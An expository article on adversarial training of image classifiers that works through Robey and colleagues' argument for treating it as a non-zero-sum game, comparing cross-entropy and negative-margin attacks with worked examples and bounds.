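# Adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game: the surrogate-loss critique and the BETA method

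## Adversarial training, surrogate losses and zero-sum games

Adversarial training makes machine-learning classifiers, mostly image classifiers, resistant to small deliberate changes in their inputs. During training, an attack algorithm makes the small change to each image that looks most damaging to the classifier, which then learns from the altered image instead of the original. Researchers usually describe this as a game between an attacker, who picks the alteration, and a defender, who sets the classifier's parameters. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the standard form of the game in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this form gives the attacker the wrong quantity to maximise.

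### Classification error and its stand-in

A classifier sorts inputs into K classes. Most experiments in this literature use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* divides them into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, and K is 10.

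The classifier is a function $f_\theta$, where θ stands for the adjustable weights of a neural network. It maps the image x to K raw scores, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest logit. If y is the correct class, the classification error (or 0-1 loss) on x is 1 when the prediction differs from y and 0 when it matches. The average over many images is the error rate, which training is meant to reduce.

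Neural networks learn by gradient methods, which at each step compute and make the small change in θ that would lower the objective fastest. The classification error is useless for this purpose because it is flat except where the prediction changes, so its gradient is either zero or undefined. For example, if three classes have logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the error is 0. It stays 0 if the first logit falls to 1.9 or 1.1, but jumps to 1 as soon as that logit drops below 1.

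Practitioners therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the classification error. The usual choice is cross-entropy. It first turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, and then takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) = -\log \frac{e^{f_\theta(x)_y}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_\theta(x)_j}}$$

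For the logits (2, 1, 0), the correct class has probability 0.67 and the loss, in natural logarithms, is 0.41. Lowering the first logit to 1.9 raises the loss to 0.44. The prediction is the same in both cases, but the loss changes, so a gradient method has a nonzero gradient to use.

An inequality justifies replacing the classification error with a surrogate loss. Robey and colleagues describe a surrogate as a differentiable upper bound on the classification error, which means it is at least 1 wherever the error is 1 and at least 0 elsewhere. If the average surrogate loss is 0.05, the error rate on the same data is therefore at most 5%. Cross-entropy with natural logarithms doesn't satisfy this bound. When the classifier gets an image wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has probability at most one half and the loss is at least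 log 2. That is about 0.69 in natural logarithms but exactly 1 in base 2, so the bound holds if we use base-2 logarithms. Changing the base only multiplies the loss by a constant, so it doesn't change the best θ.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier with a low error rate on ordinary images can still fail on images that differ from them only slightly. Let η be a perturbation, a list of numbers to add to x. An adversarial example is an input x + η that the classifier gets wrong although it gets x right, where η is no larger than a fixed perturbation budget ε:

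$$\arg\max_i f_\theta(x)_i = y, \qquad \arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta)_i \neq y, \qquad \|\eta\| \le \varepsilon$$

The size of η is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the list. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is ε = 8/255. Colour values range from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, raising or lowering each by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range.

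Mądry and colleagues trained a network on unaltered images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and it reached 99.2% accuracy on the evaluation set. An attack using a single gradient step with a budget of 0.3, on pixel values between 0 and 1, cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

The 8/255 budget is a convention, and some researchers think it is a poor one. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses it for its CIFAR-10 ranking. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) identifies that ranking as the leaderboard's most commonly reported task, and argues that attacks at this budget are unrealistically strong, since even simple detection algorithms pick out the altered images almost perfectly. This objection is about the budget's relevance to practical applications. A shared budget is still convenient for comparing attacks or training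 methods, and Robey and colleagues use 8/255 throughout.

### The minimax problem

A defender who expects an attack wants the classifier to be right on x and on everything within the budget around x. With the classification error as the objective, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(X+\eta)_i \neq Y\}\Big]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and the expectation runs over image-label pairs (X, Y) from the data distribution. For each image, the attacker looks for an allowed perturbation that causes a mistake, and the inner maximum is 1 if one exists. The expectation is therefore the robust error, the share of images on which the attacker can succeed, and the defender picks θ to make it small. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly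 under every allowed perturbation.

Neither player can work on this problem with gradients, because both face the same cliff. The common remedy is to put a surrogate where the classification error stood:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\eta\| \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(X+\eta), Y)\Big]$$

Mądry and colleagues' paper poses this second problem. They start from a general loss function, such as cross-entropy, rather than from the classification error. They also state a guarantee that if the loss is small for all perturbations within the budget, no allowed attack fools the network. By the argument about probabilities above, "small" can mean any cross-entropy below 0.69 in natural logarithms. The guarantee depends on knowing the true maximum loss over the whole budget, and finding it for a deep network is a hard, non-concave problem.

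Volkan Cevher, one of Robey's co-authors, gave a lecture with the same title as the paper, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. One slide shows the two formulas together, and Cevher annotates the general version with the question "which loss L?"

### One attack and one training step

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to approximate the inner maximum. The attack begins at a random perturbation within the budget and then repeats the following update:

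$$\eta^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\eta^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta^t), y)\big)$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the input, with the network's weights held fixed. Its sign for each colour value shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the cross-entropy. The attack uses only this sign, moving each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the cross-entropy. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge.

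For example, a colour value might start at 120 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. The random start might move it to 123. If the loss rises with this value, the next two steps bring it to 125 and 127. A third would reach 129, beyond the limit of 128, so the projection returns it to 128. It stays there until changes elsewhere in the image reverse the sign of the gradient for this value, and then it drops to 126. The attack updates all 3,072 values this way at the same time. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps when training on CIFAR-10 and twenty for their hardest test. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a related attack that moves every value by the full budget in one step.

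The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly inaccurate, since the attack increases the loss. In his course slides, *Mathematics of Data*, Cevher (2024) calls the name incorrect and adds that practitioners prefer repeated steps along the sign of the gradient to steps along the gradient itself. Mądry and colleagues describe PGD as descent on the negative of the loss, which makes the name fit the method.

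In each step of adversarial training, the algorithm draws a small batch of training images, runs PGD on each with the current weights, and adds the resulting perturbations to the images. It then computes the cross-entropy on the altered images, takes the gradient with respect to θ, and adjusts θ to lower the loss. For the next batch, it runs PGD again with the updated weights. With a ten-step attack, each update needs ten gradient computations for the inputs and one for the weights, so adversarial training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

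Adversarial training lowers the loss at the point the attacker chose, which is supposed to lower the maximum loss as well. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem, a 1966 result about differentiating a maximum, though they concede that real networks violate its assumptions. Cevher's lecture gives a case where the inference fails. Let the objective be θη, where the attacker chooses η between −1 and 1. The worst case is |θ|, which is smallest at θ = 0. At that point every η is equally bad, and if the attacker returns η = 1, a gradient step moves θ away from its optimum. Even so, the loss on adversarial inputs fell steadily during training in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

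The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* notes that local gradient search, such as PGD, gives only a lower bound on the true maximum loss, because it may miss a worse perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the maximum by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD maximises cross-entropy about as well as any gradient method could, but it doesn't show whether cross-entropy is the right loss to maximise.

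### Robust accuracy in practice, and robust overfitting

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had an accuracy of 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%. Papers often use "robust accuracy" for the result of one particular attack, so a figure means little unless the attack is known. Public leaderboards rely on AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

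Adversarial training also tends to overfit. Late in training, robust accuracy on test images falls while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, a failure that Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. In their CIFAR-10 run, robust test error under ten-step PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the steps in θ), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

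### Zero-sum, non-zero-sum and bilevel problems

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A penalty kick is an example if a goal is worth +1 to the striker and −1 to the goalkeeper, and a save is worth the reverse. The two payoffs always add up to zero, so the outcome can be described by a single number that one player tries to raise and the other tries to lower. Both minimax problems above have this form, with the attacker raising a quantity and the defender lowering it. The two problems differ only in which quantity they use.

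Suppose now that the goalkeeper also loses 0.2 whenever he dives, because diving hurts, and that the striker gains nothing from this. The payoffs no longer always sum to zero, so the game is non-zero-sum. The players are still opponents, but neither player's objective is simply the other's with the sign reversed.

A bilevel problem is an optimisation problem that contains a second one as a constraint. For example, a shop might set a price p, knowing that its customer will then buy the quantity q that maximises her own benefit, 10q − q²/2 − pq. Her best response is q = 10 − p. The shop maximises its revenue, pq, subject to that response, so it maximises p(10 − p) and charges 5. The shop and the customer maximise different functions.

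Adversarial training fits the same mould, with the defender in the shop's place. Robey and colleagues rewrite the minimax problem for the classification error in this way:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(X+\eta^\star)_i \neq Y\} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta^\star \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(X+\eta)_i \neq Y\}$$

The problem is essentially the same so far. The classification error appears in both places, and the game is still zero-sum. But we can now replace each occurrence with a different smooth surrogate.

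### The claim

Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre, George Pappas, Hamed Hassani and Volkan Cevher, of the University of Pennsylvania and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, posted their paper as a preprint on 19 June 2023 and published it at ICLR 2024. They argue that cross-entropy is a valid surrogate for classification error when the defender minimizes it, but not when the attacker maximizes it. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it limits the error, but an attacker can raise it without causing a misclassification. The usual substitution, they write, "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier, and they blame it for both weak attacks and robust overfitting.

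"Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" proposes that the defender keep minimising cross-entropy while the attacker maximises the negative margin, which is the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the correct one and is positive when the wrong class has the higher logit. The game is no longer zero-sum because the two players optimise different functions. The paper uses this formulation to derive an attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), and a training method built on it, BETA-AT. It reports that the attack almost matches AutoAttack's estimates of robust accuracy and that the training method avoids robust overfitting.

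## What the attacker should maximise

Robey and colleagues begin their case against cross-entropy with an attack on a single image. The classifier is fixed, and the attacker has to find an allowed perturbation that changes its prediction. They call the weakness of the usual approach "Limitation I: Weak attackers" and support the claim with a one-line inequality and two small numerical examples.

### High loss without a mistake

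Let η* be a perturbation that maximises the surrogate loss ℓ within the budget. Since ℓ is an upper bound on the classification error, Robey and colleagues point out that the attacker can conclude only this about η*:

$$\mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta^\star)_i \neq y\} \;\le\; \max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)$$

A small right-hand side is useful to a defender, but an attacker wants the left-hand side to be 1, which a large right-hand side doesn't guarantee. Robey and colleagues write that the right-hand side can be "arbitrarily large" while the left-hand side is 0. An attack could therefore solve its optimisation problem perfectly and still return an image that the classifier labels correctly, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere within the budget. More computing time wouldn't help, because the attack has already maximised its objective.

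Their Example 1 compares two outputs that a classifier might produce. There are K classes, the first is correct, and c is a small offset. (Robey and colleagues write the offset as ε, but it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.)

$$z_A = \left(\tfrac1K + c,\; \tfrac1K - c,\; \tfrac1K, \dots, \tfrac1K\right), \qquad z_B = (0.5 - c,\; 0.5 + c,\; 0, \dots, 0)$$

Suppose a classifier assigns probabilities to ten classes, and an attacker can reach either of two outputs. Output A gives the correct class 0.11, the second class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so the prediction is right. Output B gives the correct class 0.49 and the second class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong. The cross-entropy is −log 0.11 = 2.21 for A and −log 0.49 = 0.71 for B. An attacker who maximised cross-entropy would therefore choose A and miss the adversarial example.

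The reason is that cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. In output A this probability is down to 0.11, but the rest is split among nine wrong classes, none of which is more probable than the correct one. In output B the correct class keeps almost half of the probability, but a single wrong class has slightly more than half. The classifier makes a mistake when one wrong class is more probable than the correct one, whatever the probabilities of the other classes.

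Example 1 doesn't give a classifier and an image for which both outputs lie within the same budget. An appendix to the paper provides them, using a tiny but complete classifier.

### The negative margin, and a classifier that separates the two objectives

Robey and colleagues want the attacker to maximise the negative margin instead. For each wrong class j, it is

$$M_\theta(x, y)_j = f_\theta(x)_j - f_\theta(x)_y$$

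Leaving ties aside, the classifier is wrong exactly when at least one of these K − 1 numbers is positive. The attacker therefore looks for the perturbation that makes the largest of them as large as possible:

$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \max_{j \neq y}\; M_\theta(x+\eta, y)_j$$

Unlike the classification error, the negative margin for a given class changes whenever the two logits change by different amounts, so the attacker can maximise it with a gradient method.

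In the appendix's example, an "image" consists of two numbers, and a linear classifier assigns it the three logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The attack starts from x = (0, −1), where the logits are (1, 0, 0) and the first class is correct. The attacker can add any perturbation η whose ℓ2 norm, or straight-line length, is at most 0.8. This changes the logits to (1 − η₂, −η₁, η₁). Raising η₂ lowers the logit of the correct class. Changing η₁ raises the logit of one wrong class and lowers that of the other by the same amount.

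The cross-entropy after the perturbation is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\eta_2 - 1}\left(e^{\eta_1} + e^{-\eta_1}\right)\right)$$

The cross-entropy loss is largest on the edge of the circle, where η₂ = √(0.64 − η₁²), so the attacker only has to choose η₁. Robey and colleagues read the best value, η₁ = 0, off a plot, and a short calculation confirms it. The slope of the logarithm of the product inside the bracket is tanh η₁ − η₁/√(0.64 − η₁²). This is negative for every η₁ between 0 and 0.8, because tanh η₁ is smaller than η₁ and the square root is smaller than 1. By symmetry, negative values of η₁ are no better. The cross-entropy attacker therefore uses the whole budget to lower the correct class's logit.

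The negative margin for the third class is η₁ + η₂ − 1. Its maximum over the circle lies in the diagonal direction, at (0.57, 0.57), and equals 0.8√2 − 1, or about 0.13. (The second class gives the mirror image, with the same value.)

| Perturbation | Logits | Cross-entropy | Largest negative margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.55 | −1 | right |
| (0, 0.8), maximises cross-entropy | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.97 | −0.2 | right |
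| (0.57, 0.57), maximises the margin | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | 0.13 | wrong |

The adversarial example has a lower cross-entropy than the harmless perturbation, so an attacker with unlimited computing power would still pass it over.

Robey and colleagues do the calculation only for a budget of 0.8, but it applies to every other budget too. The largest reachable margin is ε√2 − 1, so adversarial examples exist once the budget exceeds 0.707. For any budget up to 1, the cross-entropy maximiser stays at (0, ε), where the correct class is still ahead by 1 − ε. The cross-entropy attack therefore fails for budgets between 0.707 and 1, and succeeds above 1.

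The failure also depends on the scale of the logits, which has no effect on the classifier's decisions. Doubling all three logits leaves every prediction unchanged. It also doubles every margin, so the same perturbation still maximises the margin. But the maximiser of cross-entropy moves from (0, 0.8) to about (0.48, 0.64) or its mirror image, where the classifier is wrong. The attack now fails only for budgets between 0.707 and about 0.722. Because the cross-entropy sums exponentials of the logits, larger logits make the leading wrong class dominate the sum more, and the attacker gains less by keeping two wrong classes level.

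The example also depends on the shape of the budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the usual kind on CIFAR-10, the attacker can push η₁ and η₂ to the limit at the same time. Both objectives are then maximised at the same corners of the square, so the example no longer shows a difference between them.

However, another example works under either norm. Let the perturbation be a single number η between −1 and 1, and let there be three wrong classes. One has the negative margin 1.1η − 1, and the other two both have −0.9η − 1. At η = 1, the first class scores 0.1 above the correct one, and the cross-entropy is 0.88. At η = −1, the other two each score 0.1 below the correct one, and the cross-entropy is 1.08. An attacker maximising cross-entropy therefore chooses η = −1 and fails to cause a misclassification. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are identical for a single number, so the misalignment isn't specific to ℓ2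 budgets.

### Proposition 1

Robey and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that an attacker who maximises the negative margin never has this problem. Let (j*, η*) be any pair of a wrong class and an allowed perturbation that maximises the negative margin, and let m* be the maximum. If m* is positive, x + η* is an adversarial example. Otherwise, no adversarial example exists for this image. In both cases, η* maximises the classification error.

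To prove this, suppose first that m* is positive. Then class j* has a higher logit than the correct class at x + η*, so the classifier doesn't predict y and the classification error is 1, its maximum. If m* is negative, every wrong class has a lower logit than the correct class at every allowed perturbation. The error is then 0 for all of them, so any allowed perturbation maximises it, including η*.

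The proof in the paper's appendix stops there, although the proposition also covers m* = 0, where the best the attacker can do is a tie. The proposition still holds if we count all ties as correct, since no adversarial example exists, or all ties as errors, since η* is then an adversarial example. It could fail only if some ties were broken in favour of the correct class and others against it, and exact ties are too rare to matter in practice.

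Robey and colleagues call the two maximisation problems equivalent, which is slightly too strong. Cevher states the result on a lecture slide as a one-way implication: whatever maximises the margin also maximises the classification error. An attacker needs only this direction. The converse is false, since an adversarial example with a margin of 0.01 causes a mistake just as one with a margin of 5 does.

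The paper's motivation for the margin is similarly loose. Robey and colleagues argue that the defender should minimise an upper bound on the classification error and the attacker should maximise a lower bound. The negative margin isn't a lower bound, because it can be 5 when the error is 1. Capping it at 1 would make it a lower bound without changing which perturbations give it a positive value. The margin is useful because its sign shows whether the classifier is wrong.

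*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced AutoAttack, had already noted that the global maximum of the margin is positive if an adversarial example exists. Proposition 1 adds the converse and uses it to reformulate the attacker's problem in adversarial training.

The proposition is about exact maximisers. For a linear classifier, we can write the maximiser down, as in the example above. For a deep network, the negative margin is a non-concave function of the image, just as cross-entropy is, and a gradient method may stop short of the maximum. This affects only one half of the proposition. An attacker who finds any perturbation that makes the function positive has an adversarial example, even if a larger value is possible. But if the search ends at a negative value, a better perturbation may exist,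 so the attacker can't conclude that the image is safe. Robey and colleagues write that the attacker can maximise the classification error "directly using first-order optimization methods", but they have shown only that the margin is the right function to give to such a method, not that the method will find its maximum.

The proposition also applies only to a single image and a fixed classifier, so it does not justify comparing classifiers by their margins. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) ask which losses always rank classifiers in the same order as robust error does, when each classifier is scored by the worst average loss an attacker can inflict on it. They find that only the classification error itself does, up to a positive multiple and an added constant for each label. They also prove that, with either cross-entropy or the margin, a classifier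 that fails on almost every image can have a lower worst-case loss than one that never fails.

Suppose that, after the strongest possible attack, one classifier is wrong on 99 of 100 images, each with a negative margin of 0.01, and right on the last with a negative margin of −10. Its average negative margin is about −0.09. A second classifier is right on all 100 images, each with a negative margin of −0.01, so its average is −0.01. The first classifier looks better because its average is lower, although it fails on 99% of the images. The attacker should therefore use the margin to search for perturbations, and then count mistakes to measure robustness.

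### How far cross-entropy can mislead an attacker

Both examples show that the cross-entropy maximiser can fail, but Robey and colleagues don't work out how far the two objectives can diverge. We can derive limits from a formula that Le and colleagues use, which writes cross-entropy in terms of the negative margins:

$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{M_\theta(x,y)_j}\Big)$$

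When the classifier is right, all K − 1 margins are negative, so each exponential is below 1 and the loss is below log K. When it is wrong, the loss is at least log 2, as shown earlier. With ten classes, the classifier must therefore be wrong if the cross-entropy is above 2.30 and right if it is below 0.69. Between these values, it could be either. The upper limit of this uncertain range rises with the number of classes, to 4.61 for a hundred and 6.91 for a thousand.

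This limits how far the phrase "arbitrarily large" applies. In Example 1, Robey and colleagues let the number of classes K grow without bound, so log K goes to infinity, though slowly. For a given classification problem, log K is a constant, and on CIFAR-10 the cross-entropy of a correctly classified image never reaches 2.31. Upper bounds in general can be arbitrarily large on correctly classified images, but this is uninteresting, because we could add 1,000 to any upper bound and it would still be an upper bound. Adding a constant doesn't move the maximiser, so the size of the loss isn't what misleads the attacker.

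Cross-entropy misleads the attacker because it adds up contributions from all the wrong classes, whereas a mistake depends only on the highest-scoring one. Maximising an upper bound on the classification error does not alone cause this problem. One version of the hinge loss equals 1 plus the largest negative margin, or 0 if that sum is negative. It is also an upper bound on the error, because it is never below 0 and is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong. But it rises with the largest negative margin, so whenever an adversarial example exists, the two have the same maximisers and an attacker can maximise either one.

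With two classes there is only one wrong class, so the sum has a single term and cross-entropy is log(1 + e^M). This rises whenever M rises, so the two objectives have the same maximiser and Limitation I disappears. In Example 1 with K = 2, output A becomes (0.51, 0.49), with a loss of 0.67, and the cross-entropy attacker correctly chooses output B, which has a loss of 0.71.

For more than two classes, we can bound the margin at which an exact cross-entropy maximiser can still fail. At the perturbation that maximises the margin, one term of the sum equals e^{m*}, so the cross-entropy there is at least log(1 + e^{m*}). The cross-entropy maximiser must have at least as high a loss. If the classifier is nevertheless right at that maximiser, its loss there is below log K. Together these give

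$$\log(1 + e^{m^\star}) < \log K, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad m^\star < \log(K - 1)$$

For ten classes the limit is 2.20, the margin at which the wrong class is nine times as probable as the correct one. If any allowed perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image reaches this margin, then the exact maximiser of cross-entropy is also an adversarial example. For three classes the limit is 0.69, and the margin of 0.13 in the appendix's example is well below that.

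A failure near the limit would also require an unusual image. The terms of the sum at the cross-entropy maximiser must add up to at least e^{m*}, and each is below 1 if the classifier is right at that point. At least three wrong classes must therefore contribute for the maximiser to miss an adversarial example with a margin of 1, and at least eight of the nine wrong classes on CIFAR-10 for a margin of 2. There is little room for this kind of error when an image could pass for a cat or a dog but nothing else.

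The paper's introduction therefore goes too far in claiming that maximising cross-entropy "provides no guarantee". There is a guarantee when the attacker can reach a large enough margin, but it doesn't cover images near the decision boundary, where the best reachable margin is small. These images also matter most for a precise estimate of robust accuracy, since a slightly stronger attack changes whether they count as robust. We can't determine from the derivation how many images in a real test set fall outside the guarantee and are also misjudged, and Robey and colleagues give no count.

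### Misaligned objective or failed optimisation

Well before 2023, researchers knew that attacks on cross-entropy often miss adversarial examples. They had a different explanation, which was that these attacks fail to maximise cross-entropy in the first place. Both problems are visible in the gradient. Croce and Hein write it in terms of the logits, and collecting terms turns their formula into

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, \nabla_x M_\theta(x, y)_j$$

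where p_j is the probability that the classifier gives to class j. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the margins. If several wrong classes have similar weights, the attack moves in a compromise direction that may favour none of them. In the three-class example, the second and third classes begin with equal weights, their sideways pulls cancel, and the gradient points straight up. This is Limitation I at work. But if the classifier is very confident in the correct class, all the weights are close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. The attack may then never leave the neighbourhood of the original image, wherever the maximum lies.

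In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, an early comparison of attack objectives, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested seven. Their attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong class, rather than working within a fixed budget. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the objective. They described the objective based on cross-entropy as the worst. On 1,000 handwritten-digit instances with randomly chosen target classes, it still succeeded every time, while three of the others failed on 45% or more. But it needed larger changes, with an average ℓ2 size of 4.35 against 3.47 for an objective based on the difference between logits.

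Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the size of the gradient. For the cross-entropy objective, it averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, a factor of roughly half a million. A constant large enough to move the attack away from the original image is far too large near the adversarial example, so the attack overshoots. Their explanation is about how the attack reaches the adversarial example and doesn't involve a wrong maximiser. The experiment is also unlikely to show Limitation I, since an attack without a perturbation budget can continue until the model misclassifies the image.

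*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation* reached a similar diagnosis on CIFAR-10.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) describes tests of Carlini and Wagner's attack on two small networks. The attack succeeded on every image when its objective used the logits, but when the objective was computed from the probabilities or the cross-entropy, it failed on some images, all of which had a cross-entropy that was numerically zero. According to the paper, this happens because logits change roughly linearly as the image changes, while the loss can change exponentially.

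Croce and Hein showed that the scale of the logits can strongly affect PGD. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm until the computer rounds it to zero. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had very large logits, using 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and the attack was ineffective. When they divided the logits by constants of up to 1,000, which changes no prediction, the same attack estimated the network's robustness much more accurately.

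This experiment helps to separate the two explanations, because they imply opposite effects of scale. Larger logits bring the maximiser of cross-entropy closer to that of the margin, as the doubled classifier showed, so shrinking the logits should worsen misalignment. Croce and Hein shrank them and the attack improved, so failed optimisation was clearly the main problem for this network.

Another of their comparisons shows that an aligned objective doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the largest negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so that rescaling the logits has no effect. DLR and the plain margin are both aligned with the classification error because they are positive only when the classifier is wrong, so exactly maximising either would find an adversarial example if one existed.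 Yet on some networks the attack on the plain margin did up to 21% worse than the attack on DLR, a gap that misalignment can't explain.

The case for misalignment is stronger on networks that have had ordinary adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' restart experiment suggests that PGD comes close to maximising cross-entropy on such networks, so if a margin attack still finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, the choice of objective is a plausible cause. Croce and Hein found margin attacks stronger on average across 43 robust models, but their collection mixes ordinary adversarially trained networks with defences that disrupt gradients, so the average can't be used to determine whether the objective or the disrupted gradients explain the difference.

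When the cross-entropy attack fails on an image and the margin attack succeeds, comparing the cross-entropy at the two results could show why. If it is higher at the adversarial example, the cross-entropy attack failed to maximise its own objective. If it is lower, as in the three-class example (0.92 against 0.97), the harmless perturbation scored higher on that objective. On CIFAR-10, the comparison is unnecessary when the adversarial example has a margin above 2.20, because its cross-entropy must then exceed that of any correctly classified image. Robey and colleagues don't report this check, so they show that misalignment can defeat an attack but not how often it does.

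Either explanation gives an attacker reason to switch to the margin. For a given wrong class, the margin's gradient is the difference between two logit gradients, so it isn't scaled down by probabilities and other classes don't change its direction.

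## What the defender should minimise

Robey and colleagues extend their argument from attacks to training under the heading "Limitation II: Ineffective defenders". A cross-entropy attack may return a harmless perturbation even when an adversarial example exists, so they conclude that training on such perturbations is not guaranteed to improve robustness. This is why they say the surrogate loss "voids all guarantees".

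### The bilevel problem

As a remedy, they take the two-level minimax problem, which they acknowledge is still a zero-sum game, and replace the classification error on each level separately. The attacker gets the negative margin, which loses nothing by Proposition 1, and the defender gets cross-entropy, as in ordinary training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,\ell(f_\theta(X+\eta^\star), Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta^\star \in \arg\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \max_{j \neq Y}\; M_\theta(X+\eta, Y)_j$$

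The game stops being zero-sum at this step. In the three-class example with a budget of 0.8, the attacker picks a perturbation that gives the defender a loss of 0.92, although another allowed perturbation would give a loss of 0.97.

The maximum over wrong classes isn't smooth where two classes tie, so Robey and colleagues split the attacker's problem into K − 1 smooth problems, one for each wrong class, and keep the perturbation with the largest margin. Several perturbations may share the largest margin but differ in cross-entropy, and the constraint doesn't determine which of them the defender faces. The bound in the next part holds for any of them.

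Zhang and colleagues had already proposed a two-level formulation in 2022 to justify a fast training method called FastAT. Robey and colleagues call it "pseudo-bilevel" because its attacker's objective depends on a random starting point as well as on θ. Zhang's formulation also simplifies the attacker's objective to a linear function, whereas Robey's keeps the full negative margin.

### Both formulations bound the robust error

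If the attacker solves its problem exactly, the standard formulation does come with a guarantee. Let ℓ₂ be cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms, which is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, and let η_M be a perturbation that maximises the negative margin for a given image. If an adversarial example exists, the classifier is wrong at η_M, so ℓ₂ is at least 1 there. If none exists, the robust error on this image is 0, and ℓ₂ is never negative. The loss at η_M also can't exceed the largest loss within the budget. Therefore

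$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta)_i \neq y\} \;\le\; \ell_2(f_\theta(x+\eta_M), y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell_2(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)$$

Averaged over the data, the left side is the robust error, the middle is the objective in the bilevel problem, and the right side is the objective in standard adversarial training. In the three-class example, these values are 1, 1.33 and 1.40.

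Limitation II leaves out the difference between a perturbation and its loss. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy may not fool the classifier, which matters to an evaluator who counts mistakes. But the defender minimises the loss at that perturbation, and this loss is at least as high as the loss at any adversarial example. In the three-class example, the cross-entropy attack returns a correctly classified input, but the loss there is 1.40, which is higher than the loss at the adversarial example that the margin attack finds.

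The bilevel problem does give the tighter bound, and we can work out how much tighter. As before, let m* be the largest negative margin that the attacker can reach, so that the cross-entropy at η_M is at least log(1 + e^{m*}). At every allowed perturbation, each of the K − 1 margins is at most m*, which also limits the cross-entropy from above. Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + u)ⁿ ≥ 1 + nu, connects the two:

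$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta), y) \;\le\; \log\big(1 + (K-1)e^{m^\star}\big) \;\le\; (K-1)\log\big(1+e^{m^\star}\big) \;\le\; (K-1)\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\eta_M), y)$$

With ten classes, the standard objective is therefore at most nine times the bilevel one. That factor is large when the losses are moderate, but any sequence of classifiers that brings one objective to zero also brings the other to zero. With two classes, the factor is 1 and the objectives are identical.

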